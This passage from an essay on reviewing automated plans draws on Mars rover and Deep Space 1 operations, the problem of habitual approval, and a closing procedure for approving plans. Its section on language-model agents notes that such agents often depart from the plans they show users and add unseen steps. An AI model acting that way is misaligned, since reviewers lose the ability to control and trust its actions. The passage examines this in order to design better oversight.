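In the cases of the sand ripples, the camera on Deep Space 1 and the spacing of the atmospheric pictures, people knew or wanted something that the planner's inputs didn't contain. A validator has the same inputs as the planner, so it would have had no basis for rejecting the plans.

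However, reviewers can only use the evidence available to them. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone et al., 2025) describes two occasions when the rover's wheels jammed against rocks while it was steering. Only a small part of each rock showed above the ground. The team then avoided turns on the spot and ordered shorter movements in that area. These changes limited the damage that a rock could do even if nobody had seen it.

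People are also poor at checking many interactions at once. Perseverance's 384 plans included 11,864 activities that people had requested, or about 31 per plan. A 30-minute review meeting would allow about a minute for each activity, but less than four seconds for each of the 465 possible pairs. A program should therefore check whether activities compete for the arm, the battery or the radio, and people should spend the meeting on what the program can't check.

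Caution also slows progress. In 2024, Perseverance reached ground where its automatic driving system often couldn't find a path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could safely see. The rover averaged 43 metres per drive, compared with 130 metres for drives with the automatic system, though some of this difference was due to the difficult ground rather than human planning.

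### Habitual approval

When most plans are good, people may start to approve them without reading them. This is hard to detect from the results. Suppose 8 of 400 plans contain a fault that a careful reviewer could notice, and reviewers never refuse a good plan:

| Reviewer | Faulty plans refused | Faulty plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 2 | 98.5% |
| Hurried | 2 | 6 | 99.5% |
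| Approves everything | 0 | 8 | 100% |

The hurried reviewer lets through three times as many faulty plans as the careful one, but their approval rates differ by only one percentage point. A high approval rate could mean that the plans are good or that nobody is reading them. To tell which, a team would have to include plans with known faults in its rehearsals and count how many the reviewers catch.

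MAPGEN's approval meeting offered some protection against approving plans out of habit. The person who signed the plan had to explain it to scientists who might have lost an observation and to specialists responsible for the rover's safety, all of whom had their own reasons to look for problems. A user who clicks "approve" alone has no such audience and may be impatient for the work to start.

### Software agents that ask for approval

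Some agents based on language models show the user a plan before they act. A coding assistant might propose removing old log files, updating the settings and running the tests. The user can read this plan easily, but a validator can't check it because no domain model defines the steps.

For example, "remove old log files" doesn't specify which files are old or whether they need a backup. In a symbolic plan, the action of deleting a file could have these preconditions:

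```
(and (log-file ?file)
     (older-than-30-days ?file)
     (backed-up ?file))
```

A validator would reject the plan if one of the files had no backup. With the plain-language version, each reader has to guess the conditions, and the agent may act on different ones. Even a careful reviewer may approve something different from what the agent will do.

Perseverance's activities are specified in much more detail. Slides from JPL (2025) list the information in each one, including its duration, average and maximum power, heating zones, earliest and latest start times, cut-off time and dependencies on other activities. The rover's software uses this information when it runs the plan, so the conditions that people approve also limit what the rover does.

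Approving a plain-language plan may not limit the agent at all, because language models often depart from the plans they state. The agent can also add steps the user never saw.

Asking for permission before every action can get the user into the habit of agreeing, especially when a task takes 60 actions and nearly all of them are harmless. A better approach is for a program to enforce simple limits, such as never deleting anything outside one folder, and to ask the user only about actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The program only has to recognise the restricted actions reliably, which doesn't require a complete domain model.

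### A procedure for approving a plan

The evidence from these missions suggests the following procedure:

1. **Fix the inputs.** Record the exact versions of the goal, initial state and domain model, and confirm that the machine will use the same files. The goals on Deep Space 1 differed from those in the tests.
2. **Run the automatic checks.** Validate the plan, check the safety rules and simulate the commands in their final form. Don't waive a rule without finding out why it exists.
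3. **Look for evidence that the planner didn't have.** For the rover's ridge plan, this could be a recent photograph of the sandy road. Give most attention to steps that are new, hard to undo or dependent on old information.
4. **Ask what is missing.** Find out which requests the planner left out and why, and ask for an alternative to any step that seems odd.
5. **Make someone defend the plan.** The person who signs it should explain it to people with different priorities, and someone should write down each change and the reason for it. If nobody can explain the plan in the time available, shorten it or postpone it.
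6. **Approve the limits as well as the steps.** If the machine can change the plan, set the latest start times, cut-offs and minimum battery charge, and consider what could happen within them.
7. **Prepare for faults outside the plan.** Test the software that will carry it out, and make sure that operators can stop it and return the machine to a safe state.
8. **Test the reviewers.** Include faulty plans in rehearsals, and compare the faults that people catch with those that appear only when real plans run.
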